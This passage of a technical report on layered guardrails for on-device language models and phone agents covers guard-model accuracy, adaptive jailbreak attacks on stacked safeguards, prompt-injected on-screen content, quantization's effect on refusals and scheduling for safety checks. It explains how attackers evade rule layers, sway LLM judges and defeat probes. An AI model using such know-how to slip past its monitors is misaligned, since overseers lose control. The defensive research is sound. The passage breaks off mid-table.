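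A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other checks. Yang extended the rule layer with patterns for cloud systems, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count, but the layer caught no more of the actions that a stack of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions but caught a few that three judges had missed. A maker should therefore look at the cases that get past the whole stack before enlarging a guardrail.

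### Where the rule layer's advantage ends

The rule layer missed about 6% of actions in two of Yang's three collections, but its developers had tuned it on one and patched it after seeing cases from the other. In the third, which covered subjects the rules weren't written for, such as cloud accounts and software build systems, it missed 52.9%. A layer with that miss rate, paired with a judge that misses 10%, lets through more than 5% even if the two miss independently.

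The advantage was also smaller on material from outside the project. Yang ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky pieces of shell code from another team's benchmark. The rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The number of pieces that both the rules and a judge missed was roughly midway between what complete overlap and independence would produce. Because the rules and judges all missed so many, the difficulty of the code probably explains most of the overlap.

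Yang does not claim that rules and judges are independent. The correlations between them were close to zero, but they missed too few of the same cases for the data to rule out a moderate dependence. A statistical test that Yang specified before collecting the main set of judge verdicts did not establish independence for any of the four pairs.

The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody tried to defeat these checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. For such actions the rule layer's miss rate is 100%, so the joint miss rate equals the judge's. An attacker can also put text into the action to influence the judge. Yang's figures therefore apply to an agent's mistakes, or to harmful actions by someone who hasn't studied the guardrails, but they are weak evidence of how often the checks would miss a determined attacker's actions.

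### Seven safeguards under attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did use attackers that adapt to the guardrail they face. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open language model with weak safety training: two filters that examine the prompt's wording, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two probes at different layers, an instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that votes over several altered copies of the prompt. They used 100 harmful requests and repeated each attack run three times.

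With an adaptive attacker, "do these two safeguards fail together?" can mean three different things:

- whether the same harmful requests get past both when the attacker prepares a separate prompt for each safeguard
- whether both safeguards miss the same prompt, which is the quantity in the correlation formula
- how often the attacker succeeds against the whole stack

The success rate of attacks on each safeguard alone can differ widely from the success rate against both together. An attacker might be able to get every request past either safeguard, but only by using prompts that the other would catch. The two safeguards together would then be much stronger than the results of attacking them separately suggest.

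As a baseline for separate attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the correlation between two independent runs against the unprotected model. The runs succeeded on much the same requests. Their correlation averaged 0.62, with three estimates ranging from 0.56 to 0.66. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and five were above 0.62, by at most 0.026. None of the 15 could be distinguished from the correlation that appears when the attack succeeds twice on the same easy requests.

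This means that we can't use the experiment to attribute the correlation of 0.6 to similarities between particular safeguards. The safeguards still aren't independent, since 0.6 is far from zero. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how readily the unprotected model answered each request, the average association fell by 71%. We would expect this from Eckhardt and Lee's model if we replaced its hard programming inputs with requests that the task model readily answers.

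The correlations for shared prompts can be misleading without the block rates. Two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both passed on whatever the task model wrote. That correlation could be mistaken for a complete shared blind spot. Two other safeguards blocked 7 and 30 prompts, and the guard model blocked 786.

The most useful figures come from attacking the safeguards as a stack. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards let through 57% of attempts, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Combining the results of separate attacks would have predicted 47%. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested as a stack did better than its stronger member. With all seven safeguards, 2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference too small for 300 attempts to confirm. The guard model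 provided almost all of the protection, but its result depended on the attacker. It let through 19% against a different kind of attack, which made about a thirtieth as many tries.

The same stack refused far too many harmless requests. Of 100 written as counterparts to the harmful ones, the unprotected model refused 8%, and the guard model raised this to 26%. Run separately, the seven safeguards refused 60% between them, but the assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change how the task model generates its answer, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

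Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work on Llama 2, which refuses more readily. So few attacks succeeded that the baseline correlation varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between runs, too much for a useful comparison. The stack without the guard model again let through more attacks than the separate results predicted (6.3% instead of 1.3%). The experiments cover only single chat prompts and older models of 7 billion parameters, so the percentages won't carry over to a 2026 phone. The more lasting lesson is to test the assembled stack on both harmless and harmful requests.

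### The price of keeping checks apart

A designer can reduce dependence by making the checks have less in common, but a check that lacks information makes more mistakes. Zhou and colleagues measured this in SAFESHIELD, whose admission and release checks the first section described. SAFESHIELD can also look up passages in a document collection before the task model answers, and the release check then tests whether those passages support the answer.

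In one experiment, the system looked up passages and used them to write the answer, but the release check didn't receive them. Its accuracy on 200 examples fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, nearly all because more good answers were blocked. The share of blocked answers rose from 5.5% to 34.0%. Among the answers that the check released and could verify against passages, the share faithful to the evidence barely changed, from 95.8% to 95.5%. So the extra separation caused many false alarms with no visible gain in safety.

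Because the task model and the release check share the same passages, an outdated or forged document can lead the model to write a wrong answer and the check to approve it. This experiment was unlikely to reveal that risk. In Zhou and colleagues' broader test of the search step, the right passage was among the top three results for every question, so bad evidence was hardly ever a problem. The release check also uses the task model to compare the answer with the passages, so if the model misreads a fact while writing, it may misread it again while checking.

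E-Gas engine controllers give their checker its own inputs. A phone could do the same for the release check by running a second search, ideally in a different source, but this would take more time and storage. A compromise that takes less of both is to pass on the evidence but not the earlier verdicts, so that the release check still has to reach its own. SAFESHIELD works this way, and its release check can reject an answer that every earlier step accepted.

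A check must also be able to stop the process. When Zhou and colleagues let the admission check record its rejections without enforcing them, the share of harmful requests that got through rose from 18.5% to 46.0%. When enforced, the check therefore stopped about 60% of the harmful requests that the task model's own refusals and the remaining output filters missed. It raised refusals of harmless requests by only half a percentage point, so the additional check was clearly worth having here.

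### What the four views gain and lose

The evidence weakens one argument for a separate checker with reserved compute, because models with separate weights can still miss the same cases. The checker still helps against tampering and overload, though a fault in the shared chip could disable both models. Yang's judges were large models in data centres. Small guards may share even more of their errors, because developers often train them to imitate a larger guard, and two guards trained to imitate the same one would probably miss many of the same cases. A second guard model is therefore a poor use of a phone's memory unless measurements show that it catches cases the first one misses.

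Alotaibi and Ahmed's results don't show that probes fail together more than other safeguards, even though probes have more in common with the task model than any separate guard does. Their two probes had the highest correlation of any pair, but it was within the noise. The clearer problem was that the probes stopped working under attack. The better one blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 attack prompts its attacker finally chose. Even a few extra catches on ordinary requests can justify a probe, but designers shouldn't count on it against someone trying to get past it.

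For checking by risk, correlated misses can be an advantage. If only the second stage can block a case, and p1 and p2 are the stages' miss rates on all harmful cases, the earlier formula for a cascade becomes:

- miss rate = p1 + p2 − P(both miss)

If the two stages of a cascade miss 5% and 10% independently, the cascade misses 14.5%. If the second stage would also miss everything the first one misses, the cascade misses only 10%. A small and a large version of the same guard model could therefore work well in a cascade, although they would make a poor pair of redundant checks. Overlap in false alarms makes a cascade worse, because the second stage corrects fewer of them.

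Limits on what the device may do benefit the most, because the rule layer's misses overlapped little with the judges'. But Yang's rules only matched patterns in text, so the result may not apply to rules Yang didn't test, such as a cap on payments or motor speed.

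## What extra compute buys for the task and for the check

After choosing the guardrails, a designer has to decide how large each should be. A bigger guard model may stop more harmful requests, but giving that memory to the task model could make it more useful. *COGNIT-Guard* notes that researchers have rarely designed guardrails under explicit limits on delay and false alarms. Most of the evidence therefore comes from studies that changed one model at a time.

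### The allocation problem

For an average request, the designer wants to maximise

- V(t) − q × H × m(t, g) − (1 − q) × F × f(g)

The task model gets compute t and the guardrail gets compute g. The task model's work has value V. A share q of requests is harmful, a share m of those gets past both models, and each one that gets through does harm H. False alarms occur at rate f, and each causes a loss F. The two models must also fit in memory together and finish before the user gives up waiting.

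If compute were a single, finely divisible resource, designers could use the standard economic rule that, at the best split, one more unit brings the same benefit on either side. If 100 MB would add more to V in the task model than it would prevent in harm and false alarms in the guardrail, the designer should move that memory to the task model, and continue until the two gains are equal.

The rule rarely applies exactly, because developers release models in only a few sizes. A guard model also catches nothing until the device holds all its weights and has read the whole text, so giving it a tenth of the compute it needs gains nothing. Memory and time are separate limits, so a designer has to value them separately. On a phone with spare memory and a user who wants quick replies, only the added time matters. Finally, m depends on t, because changing the task model changes how many harmful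 requests it refuses by itself. In practice, the designer has to list the combinations that fit, estimate the expression for each, and pick the best.

### Larger guard models for text

Enlarging a text guard model usually improves its scores only slightly. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) lists average F1 scores on English prompts for the three Qwen3Guard guard models: 82.4 with 0.6 billion parameters, 83.3 with 4 billion and 83.9 with 8 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the largest model would take up 3.7 GB more than the smallest for a gain of 1.5 points.

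Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained small guards to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one and compared them on the same prompts:

| Guard | Parameters | Harmful prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped | Time on a desktop CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| Qwen2.5 with an adapter | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | – |

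The smallest guard stopped the most harmful prompts, but it also stopped twice as many harmless ones as the largest did. All three let through roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts, so a phone maker can't expect to fix that by choosing the largest.

Other comparisons have mixed results on whether larger guard models perform better. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a 0.3-billion-parameter classifier came within 1.7 F1 points of the best 7-billion-parameter guard on prompts. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), the smaller of two Granite Guardian models had the higher average score. But *TRACE* (2026) found that larger models in the same guard family consistently detected more.

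Differences in training data probably explain part of this. In *ExpGuard* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter guard trained on specialised subjects beat every larger guard from other developers on a test of those subjects, while a 14-billion-parameter version had the best average over all tests. Size also seems to help with unfamiliar input. When *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) changed the language of requests, every guard whose detection rate fell significantly had fewer than 10 billion parameters, as does any guard that fits on a phone. Guards with 12 billion or more flagged too many safe requests instead.

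### MobileGrail: checking every action of a phone agent

The guard's size matters much more when it has to judge actions. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built a guard for phone agents, models that operate apps by tapping and typing. Before each action, the guard reads the user's request, the current screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps. It then decides whether the action itself would violate the user's authorisation, and whether to block it. The two decisions can differ. For example, an agent that selects the wrong recipient for a payment hasn't done any damage yet, but the guard already has good reason to block the action.

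The guard also carries a short written record from step to step, listing what the user has authorised, any requests in untrusted on-screen content, and which operations the agent has completed. If the user asks the agent to pay a number found in a chat message, the guard can still check the recipient when its three-step history no longer includes the message.

To train the guard, Zhang and colleagues prepared 32 Android apps that record the effect of every action, so that the step that does the damage can be identified. The guard, a 2-billion-parameter model, first learned to reproduce explanations and verdicts that Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cloud model, wrote for about 21,600 steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct decisions, then adjusted when the guard intervenes. The test set has 210 harmful sequences of actions, each paired with a harmless one in which the user has authorised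 the same operation.

| Guard | Violations intercepted | Violations allowed | Blocked too early | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in the cloud | 95.5% | 3.4% | 13.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted | 80.7% | 11.7% | 35.2% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, prompted | 64.5% | 34.1% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| Same 2B model, trained on Gemini's verdicts | 71.4% | 19.0% | 11.0% | 14.3% |
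| Same 2B model, with reinforcement learning added | 76.2% | 20.3% | 5.2% | 15.7% |

The first two columns don't add up to 100% because an interception counts only if the guard both blocks the action and calls it unsafe. If we count every block, the share of violations stopped rose from 66% to 81% after training on Gemini's verdicts and was 80% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning mainly helped by reducing the number of agents the guard interrupted too early.

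Training closed about 70% of the gap in interception between the prompted 2-billion-parameter model and the 27-billion-parameter one, and all of the gap in false alarms. It closed less than 40% of the interception gap with Gemini. The comparison doesn't unfairly favour the trained guard, which had only a short prompt, while the prompted models had detailed rules and worked examples. The guard also intercepted 76.0% of violations in apps it had never trained on. Training can therefore make up for much of a small model's disadvantage against a larger model without that training. But Zhang and colleagues didn't train the 27-billion-parameter model in the same way, so a large trained guard may still be far better than a small one.

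A phone maker runs this training once, in a data centre. The two stages took about 9 and 37 GPU-hours, not counting the work of building the apps and generating the examples.

The written record helped nearly as much as the training. In versions trained on another model's verdicts, removing the record cut interception from 82.8% to 72.8% and raised the share of harmless tasks interrupted from 20.5% to 35.7%. A designer should therefore check what information a guard receives before switching to a larger one.

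### What the guard costs on a phone

Zhang and colleagues ran the version of the guard trained without reinforcement learning on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a chip for flagship phones. Compressing the weights to 4 bits lowered the interception rate by at most 1.4 percentage points. Training the guard to give a one-sentence reason instead of a longer one cut its output from 118 tokens to 73 and its median delay from 5.9 seconds to 4.7. The interception rate stayed about the same, going from 71.0% to 71.4%, but the share of harmless tasks the guard interrupted rose from 10.5% to 14.3%.

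Longer reasoning doesn't always reduce errors. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter guard that wrote only a label scored 77.3 on harmful answers, slightly higher than the 76.6 of a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasoned first. Reasoning may help a phone agent's guard more, because that guard has to compare an action with a whole history.

The guard's delay of 4.7 seconds is slightly shorter than the 5.1 seconds Gemini took over the network, and the owner's screens stay on the phone. But the guard runs at every step, and the training sequences averaged almost ten steps, so checking a task of that length would take nearly 50 seconds. A cascade that skipped harmless-looking steps would save time but leave gaps in the guard's record.

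The guard's process used 3.67 GiB of memory, above the practical limit of about 2.1 GiB for an ordinary iPhone app. A version built on a 1.6-billion-parameter model needed 1.10 GiB and took 5.6 seconds, but before compression it intercepted only 59.3% of violations.

The guard also made the agent more useful. Zhang and colleagues used the version with reinforcement learning to check a 27-billion-parameter agent on 110 tasks, some of which contained attacks:

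| Outcome | Agent alone | Agent with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 48 | 58 |
| Attack fully succeeded | 13 | 3 |
| Attack partly succeeded | 12 | 18 |
| Failed for other reasons | 37 | 31 |

When the guard blocks an action, it returns an explanation of which boundary the agent crossed, and the agent can go back to the user's task. In the allocation problem, this means the guard raised V and lowered m. Partly successful attacks increased because the benchmark counts an attack that the guard interrupts midway as a partial success. The result may not hold on a phone that also runs the agent, since a 3-billion-parameter agent may be much worse at using the guard's explanations.

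### Skipping layers in the task model

A designer can make room for a guardrail by running the task model more cheaply, but the task model may then refuse fewer harmful requests. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, tested methods that let each token skip some of a model's layers. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a set of jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get around a model's refusals. The table also gives results on school mathematics problems, with compute in trillions of operations per response:

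| Method | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Compute on jailbreaks | Compute on mathematics | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 8.3% | 4.0 | 3.7 | 70.4% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.7% | 7.1 | 3.2 | 65.7% |
| DiffSkip | 31.3% | 14.0 | 6.8 | 63.3% |
| SafeDepth | 30.2% | 5.3 | 2.6 | 66.6% |

On harmful prompts, the full model did the least work because its refusals were short. It wrote 123 tokens on average, while FlexiDepth wrote 358. DiffSkip got stuck repeating itself in 92% of its answers. A designer who counts only the operations saved per token would miss both the longer answers and the repetition.

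SafeDepth, Li and Harris's own method, learns which layers to skip from feedback on the safety of complete answers. It used 30% less compute on mathematics but still gave unsafe answers more than three times as often as the full model. Some of the full model's advantage came from refusing more prompts in general, since it refused 22% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, compared with 9% for SafeDepth.

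Most of the increase in unsafe answers came from skipping layers during prefill, when the model processes the prompt. When Li and Harris made FlexiDepth use every layer during prefill, unsafe answers fell from 41.7% to 9.6%. Using every layer only during decode, when the model generates its answer, lowered them to 36.4%. A phone that generates long answers spends most of its time on decode, so it could keep much of the compute saving by skipping layers only there. However, this approach raised refusals of harmless prompts on another test from 12.0% to 27.6%.

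The experiments also support using probes. A linear probe could recognise harmful prompts from layer 16 with an AUROC of 0.946. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the activations at layer 20 indicated harm, but the model still gave a harmful answer. A probe that can block requests on its own could stop requests like these.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many specialised blocks and use only a few for each token. *SafeStart* (2026) describes a loss of safety when an operator reduces that number further, which is a related way to save compute.

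### Compressing the task model

Nearly every phone model is a compressed copy, usually at 4 bits, so the original's safety is only indirect evidence of the copy's. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, and its copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more of the harmless prompts written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

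Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. An automatic judge classified 18.0% of the original model's continuations as harmful, compared with 24.2% of the 4-bit copy's. The third model, Qwen3-4B, didn't change significantly in either test.

To find the cause, Kaya added random errors the same size as the rounding errors. These had almost no effect on average, so the shifts came from the particular pattern of rounding. With half of its rounding error, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, although the probabilities it gave to ordinary text had barely changed. A maker who checks only general quality could miss such a shift.

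Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger changes among 11 models compressed with AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. In 7 of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while a measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B lost 23 points, whereas Kaya's showed no significant shift. The two studies used different prompts and different compressed files, so a maker can infer little about safety from a label such as "AWQ". *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), an audit of 66 compressed models that Kaya cites, found that no method was consistently safest.

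The results for smaller models depend partly on how researchers measure refusals. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. When counted by keyword search, refusals appeared to fall by 4.7 points after 4-bit compression, but after correction against human labels, harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports that compliance with unsafe requests rose from 57% to 78% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model after compression. However, 42% of the compressed model's answers were incoherent and its coding score fell from 41% to 9%, so ordinary testing would have ruled the model out.

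Larger models may tolerate compression better. In *MOMAT* (2026), compression raised the attack success rate by 3 to 4 points on a 7-billion-parameter model but lowered it slightly on a 13-billion-parameter model. But differences between models can matter more than compression. In *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), Phi-3.5-mini had the best general knowledge of the small models tested but resisted only 20% to 30% of jailbreaks, while the smallest model resisted all of them when compressed to 4 bits.

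Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit copy shifted significantly. For a 3-billion-parameter model, 8 bits takes about 1.5 GB more than 4 bits, enough for three 4-bit guard models of 1 billion parameters each. The alternative, testing several 4-bit copies against the original, uses no memory on the phone. Q4_K_M, a format from the llama.cpp software, is a reasonable first candidate. It caused no significant shift in the two models Kaya tried, and refusals changed by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's six models.

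### Is checking easier than doing?

Small checkers work in embedded control because checking a result, such as Sha's sorted list, takes far less work than producing it. With language models, we need to distinguish the compute a check takes from the knowledge it needs.

Checking text takes less compute than writing it, but the saving is smaller for a phone agent because its output is also short. On the hypothetical device from the first section, a 3-billion-parameter agent that reads 2,266 tokens and writes a 20-token action would take 7.3 seconds. A 2-billion-parameter guard that reads the same amount and writes 73 tokens, as MobileGrail does, would take 5.7 seconds.

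The knowledge a guard needs is harder to reduce. Tapping "Send" transfers money in some apps and opens a confirmation page in others, and Zhang and colleagues found that a compact model has too little knowledge of the world to predict which will happen. Their scoring therefore accepts either safety verdict at such steps. The guard also needs information about what the user has authorised. They tested this on 35 pairs of identical actions, one authorised and one not. With its full record, the guard blocked the unauthorised action and allowed the authorised one in 22 pairs, but it did so in only 7 without the part about authorisation.

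A guard doesn't have to plan the task, which explains how a 2-billion-parameter model could help a 27-billion-parameter agent. But it needs much of the same understanding as the agent, and it still missed a fifth of the violations. A small learned guardrail uses less compute than a large one, but nobody has proved it correct the way engineers can prove Sha's checker correct.

Agents that perform tasks better still need a check. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested web agents on dark patterns, which are page designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend. Between the 3- and 72-billion-parameter versions of one model, task success rose from 11.7% to 38.6%, but the dark patterns' success rate also rose, from 38.5% to 73.7%. Part of that second increase may be because weak agents get lost before they reach the dark pattern. Even so, a designer who uses spare memory for a more capable agent may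 increase the harm that a guardrail has to prevent.

### Four allocations on one phone

The following comparison puts a 3-billion-parameter task model on the hypothetical device, with 500-token prompts and 200-token answers. It covers 10,000 requests and counts every loss in minutes of the owner's time. The rates are assumptions, not measurements of one product:

- Ten of the 10,000 requests are harmful. The task model would refuse seven and answer three.
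- A harmful answer costs the owner 300 minutes. A false alarm costs 1 minute, because the owner has to rephrase the request.
- Used alone, the probe stops 50% of the harmful requests that the task model would answer, and a 1-billion-parameter guard model stops 70%. Each also stops 1% of harmless requests.
- In the cascade, the probe has a lower threshold and passes 90% of those harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones to the guard model. The guard then stops 70% of the harmful requests it receives and 4% of the harmless ones.
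- A guard check takes 0.7 seconds and a probe 0.01. *Safety Beyond the Interface* measured less than 0.001 seconds for its probe, so this allows for slower hardware.
- The guard's 0.5 GB of memory has no other use, and battery life doesn't count.

| Allocation | Extra memory | Harmful answers | False alarms | Extra waiting | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | none | 3 | 0 | 0 min | 900 min |
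| Probe | very little | 1.5 | 100 | 2 min | 552 min |
| Guard model | 0.5 GB | 0.9 | 100 | 117 min | 487 min |
| Cascade | 0.5 GB | 1.1 | 40 | 13 min | 386 min |

The cascade comes first, even though it lets through more harm than the guard model alone, because it saves waiting time and false alarms. Changing one assumption at a time can put any of the other three first:

| Assumption | Original value | The ranking changes if it is | New best choice |
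|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a harmful answer | 300 min | below 28 min | No check |
| Cost of a harmful answer | 300 min | above 13 hours | Guard model |
| Harmful requests the probe passes on | 90% | below 74% | Guard model |
| Guard's false alarm rate, with the cascade's rising in proportion | 1% | above about 5% | Probe |
| Memory free for a guard | 0.5 GB | less than 0.5 GB | Probe |

The third row is the most fragile because an attacker can cause that change. The better probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment blocked none of the final attack prompts. If a cascade's probe forwards none of the harmful requests for further checking, the total loss is 953 minutes, which is more than the loss with no check.

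The false alarm rate is also easy to get wrong. Fedorov and colleagues measured 8.4% for their compressed guard, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues measured 11.5% for Llama Guard 3 1B on harmless prompts, many of them chosen to look harmful. Ordinary requests should cause fewer false alarms, but at 8.4% the owner would lose 1,226 minutes with the guard model alone, again more than with no check. A maker should measure false alarms on ordinary requests before deciding how large a guard to use.

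The assumption that memory has no other use matters just as much. The guard's 0.5 GB could instead hold another 1 billion parameters of the task model, leaving a probe as the only check. The larger model would add 361 minutes of waiting over the 10,000 requests, bringing the total loss to 913 minutes, 527 more than with the cascade. Assuming it refused harmful requests equally well, it would make up those 527 minutes if its better answers saved the owner a minute on about one request in 19.

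## Can a share of compute be guaranteed on a shared chip?

The comparison of four allocations assumed that the guard model gets compute whenever it needs it. On a real device, the task model can delay the guard model's check by keeping the processor busy, slowing access to memory or heating the chip. A phone can hold back an answer until the check finishes, so a late check only makes the user wait. A robot arm may hit someone before a late warning arrives, so its check has to finish by a deadline whatever the task model is doing.

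### What freedom from interference requires

ISO 26262 requires freedom from interference when software of different grades runs on one computer. Part 6 of the standard, which covers software, sorts the faults that engineers have to rule out into three groups. AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership that sets common software standards for cars, describes protections for each:

| Group | Example on a device with a language model | Protection |
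|---|---|---|
| Memory | The task model's software overwrites the guard's threshold | Hardware that blocks access to another program's memory |
| Timing and execution | A long prompt keeps the processor from the check | Time slots, run-time budgets, watchdogs |
| Exchange of information | The stop command gets lost on its way to the motor | Checksums and counters on each message |

Timing is the hardest of the three for a language model. Aircraft computers often give each program a fixed time slot. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) states that the aviation standard DO-178C lets a program use the shared processor only during its own slot. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021) adds that, even in the worst case, no program may use more than its share of any resource.

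AUTOSAR's operating system sets budgets for how long each program may run, how long it may block a shared resource and how often it may start. It doesn't just check for missed deadlines, because the program that misses one may have been delayed by another that ran too long.

A watchdog is a timer that resets the processor unless the software reports to it in time. One form of supervision that AUTOSAR describes measures the time between two points in a program, but it does not detect when the program never reaches the second point. A reset restarts everything on the chip, including the safety check. A guard model can take several seconds to load, so a robot that relies on one would need to keep its motors off until the guard is running again.

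Many automotive chips also have lockstep cores, which are pairs of cores that run the same instructions while a circuit compares their results. The comparison catches random hardware faults, but not software mistakes or delays that affect both cores equally. Some chips put these cores in a separate area with its own memory and clock, where a rule layer could keep running while the main processor is overloaded.

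These protections are well established on small controllers. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) finds significant difficulties in providing them on AUTOSAR's platform for more powerful car computers, the kind a language model would need.

### A schedule that drops the answer first

Engineers need to know how long a check can take before they can reserve time for it. Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, conjectures that the limit on a task's run time gets larger as engineers need more confidence in it. For example, a check might never take more than 25 milliseconds in tests, but engineers might only be willing to certify a limit of 65 milliseconds. Reserving 65 milliseconds would waste most of that time on nearly every run. Vestal therefore gives each task several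 worst-case run times, each with a different level of confidence. Mixed-criticality scheduling, which grew out of this idea, lets less important tasks use the difference between these limits until an important task needs it.

Suppose a robot's processor has two tasks:

- Every 100 milliseconds, it checks the next movement. This takes 25 milliseconds by the optimistic estimate and 65 by the pessimistic one.
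- Every 50 milliseconds, the task model starts to produce a piece of speech, which has to be ready within 40 milliseconds. Both of its estimates are 20 milliseconds, because the operating system stops it at that point.

By the pessimistic estimates, the tasks need 65 + 2 × 20 = 105 milliseconds out of every 100, so they don't fit. Always running the check first doesn't work either, because even a normal check would delay the first piece of speech to 45 milliseconds. The scheduler therefore runs speech first, but drops it if the check exceeds its optimistic time:

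| Time | Normal check | Slow check |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | Speech | Speech |
| 20–45 ms | Check finishes | Check is still running, so the scheduler drops further speech |
| 45–50 ms | Free | Check |
| 50–70 ms | Speech | Check |
| 70–85 ms | Free | Check finishes |
| 85–100 ms | Free | Free |

If the scheduler had kept the second piece of speech, the slow check would have finished at 105 milliseconds, 5 milliseconds late. On a device with a language model, the same policy makes the answer slower or shorter under load so that the check still runs. The task model can pause after a token and continue later, so it doesn't have to lose its work. Researchers call this kind of reduced service graceful degradation, the subject of *Uniprocessor Mixed Criticality Scheduling* (2018).

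The guarantee depends on the 65 milliseconds being right. Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, object that researchers use "criticality" to mean several different things. A guard model may be critical in the sense that people's safety depends on it, yet have no reliable run-time limit.

Other programs on a shared chip can slow a safety check past its time limit without changing its outputs, so testing the check for accuracy won't reveal the problem. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran a small image model on the CPU of a Jetson Orin Nano Super. The model took 14.5 milliseconds on an idle board and an average of 104 when other programs were busy, which exceeded its limit of 100, but its outputs stayed the same. On the GPU, the model stayed below 11 milliseconds,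 although that version used different software and less precise numbers. The other programs didn't use the GPU, where a task model would often run, so this result doesn't show how fast the check would be if the two shared it.

### Memory traffic crosses the partitions

Time slots and separate cores don't divide memory bandwidth. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer whose CPU and GPU share 128 GB of memory. Robot tasks on the CPU, such as mapping nearby obstacles, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long while a language model was generating text on the GPU. On a server whose GPU had its own memory, the tasks didn't slow down. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits reads about 15 GB for every token, compared with at most 1.6 GB for one run of a robot task. The GPU can also have far more memory requests waiting at once than the CPU.

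Even cutting the language model's share of the GPU's compute units from 48 to 8 barely helped in Zhang and Ma's tests. *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* (2025) explains that a fifth of a GPU's units can be enough to use all of its bandwidth. The Spark also has no way to measure or limit each program's bandwidth.

Even a limit on memory traffic in gigabytes per second might not protect the safety check. *PhaseGate* (2026) ran two test programs next to a language model on an Apple M4 computer. One read memory in order at 51 GB per second and raised the model's 95th-percentile time per token by 27%. The other jumped between addresses at only 2.4 GB per second and raised that time by 29%.

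Zhang and Ma's scheduler works around the missing controls by pausing the language model between layers. It estimates how long a CPU task will take as

- completion time = a + κ × C

Here a is the time the task takes without the language model, C is the number of gigabytes the GPU reads while the task runs, and κ is the delay per gigabyte. Suppose a task takes 40 milliseconds alone, has a deadline of 60 milliseconds, and slows by 4 milliseconds per gigabyte. The GPU may then read (60 − 40) / 4 = 5 GB before the task finishes, a third of what it must read for the 8-billion-parameter model to generate one token. The scheduler updates a and κ after every run, so it adapts when the chip gets hot or other programs start.

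It kept late results at or below its 2% target for every CPU task. With an ordinary pause command, which takes effect only after the current pass through the model, the worst-affected task was late 85% of the time in one test. But even at a 2% rate, a check that runs ten times a second is late twelve times a minute. That may be acceptable for a map that the robot soon updates, but not for an emergency stop.

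In *EdgePace*, Mei, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on a OnePlus 13 phone and three Jetson boards. On the phone, the share of camera jobs that missed their deadline fell from 66.8% to 5.8%, while the language model kept 90% of its speed. On one of the boards, the share of missed deadlines fell by only 24% to 31%, depending on the model. Mei and colleagues note that they plan with the longest run times they observed, which are not proven worst cases.

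The scheduler could protect a safety check only if it were changed to give the check priority over the language model's answer. Currently, if the answer is about to become outdated, the scheduler may let the model continue even when a camera deadline is at risk. This makes sense when the answer helps to choose the next camera view.

### Dividing a GPU between two models

If the guard model also runs on the GPU, designers can try to give it a fixed part. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, compared three NVIDIA methods:

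| Method | What it separates | Tested on |
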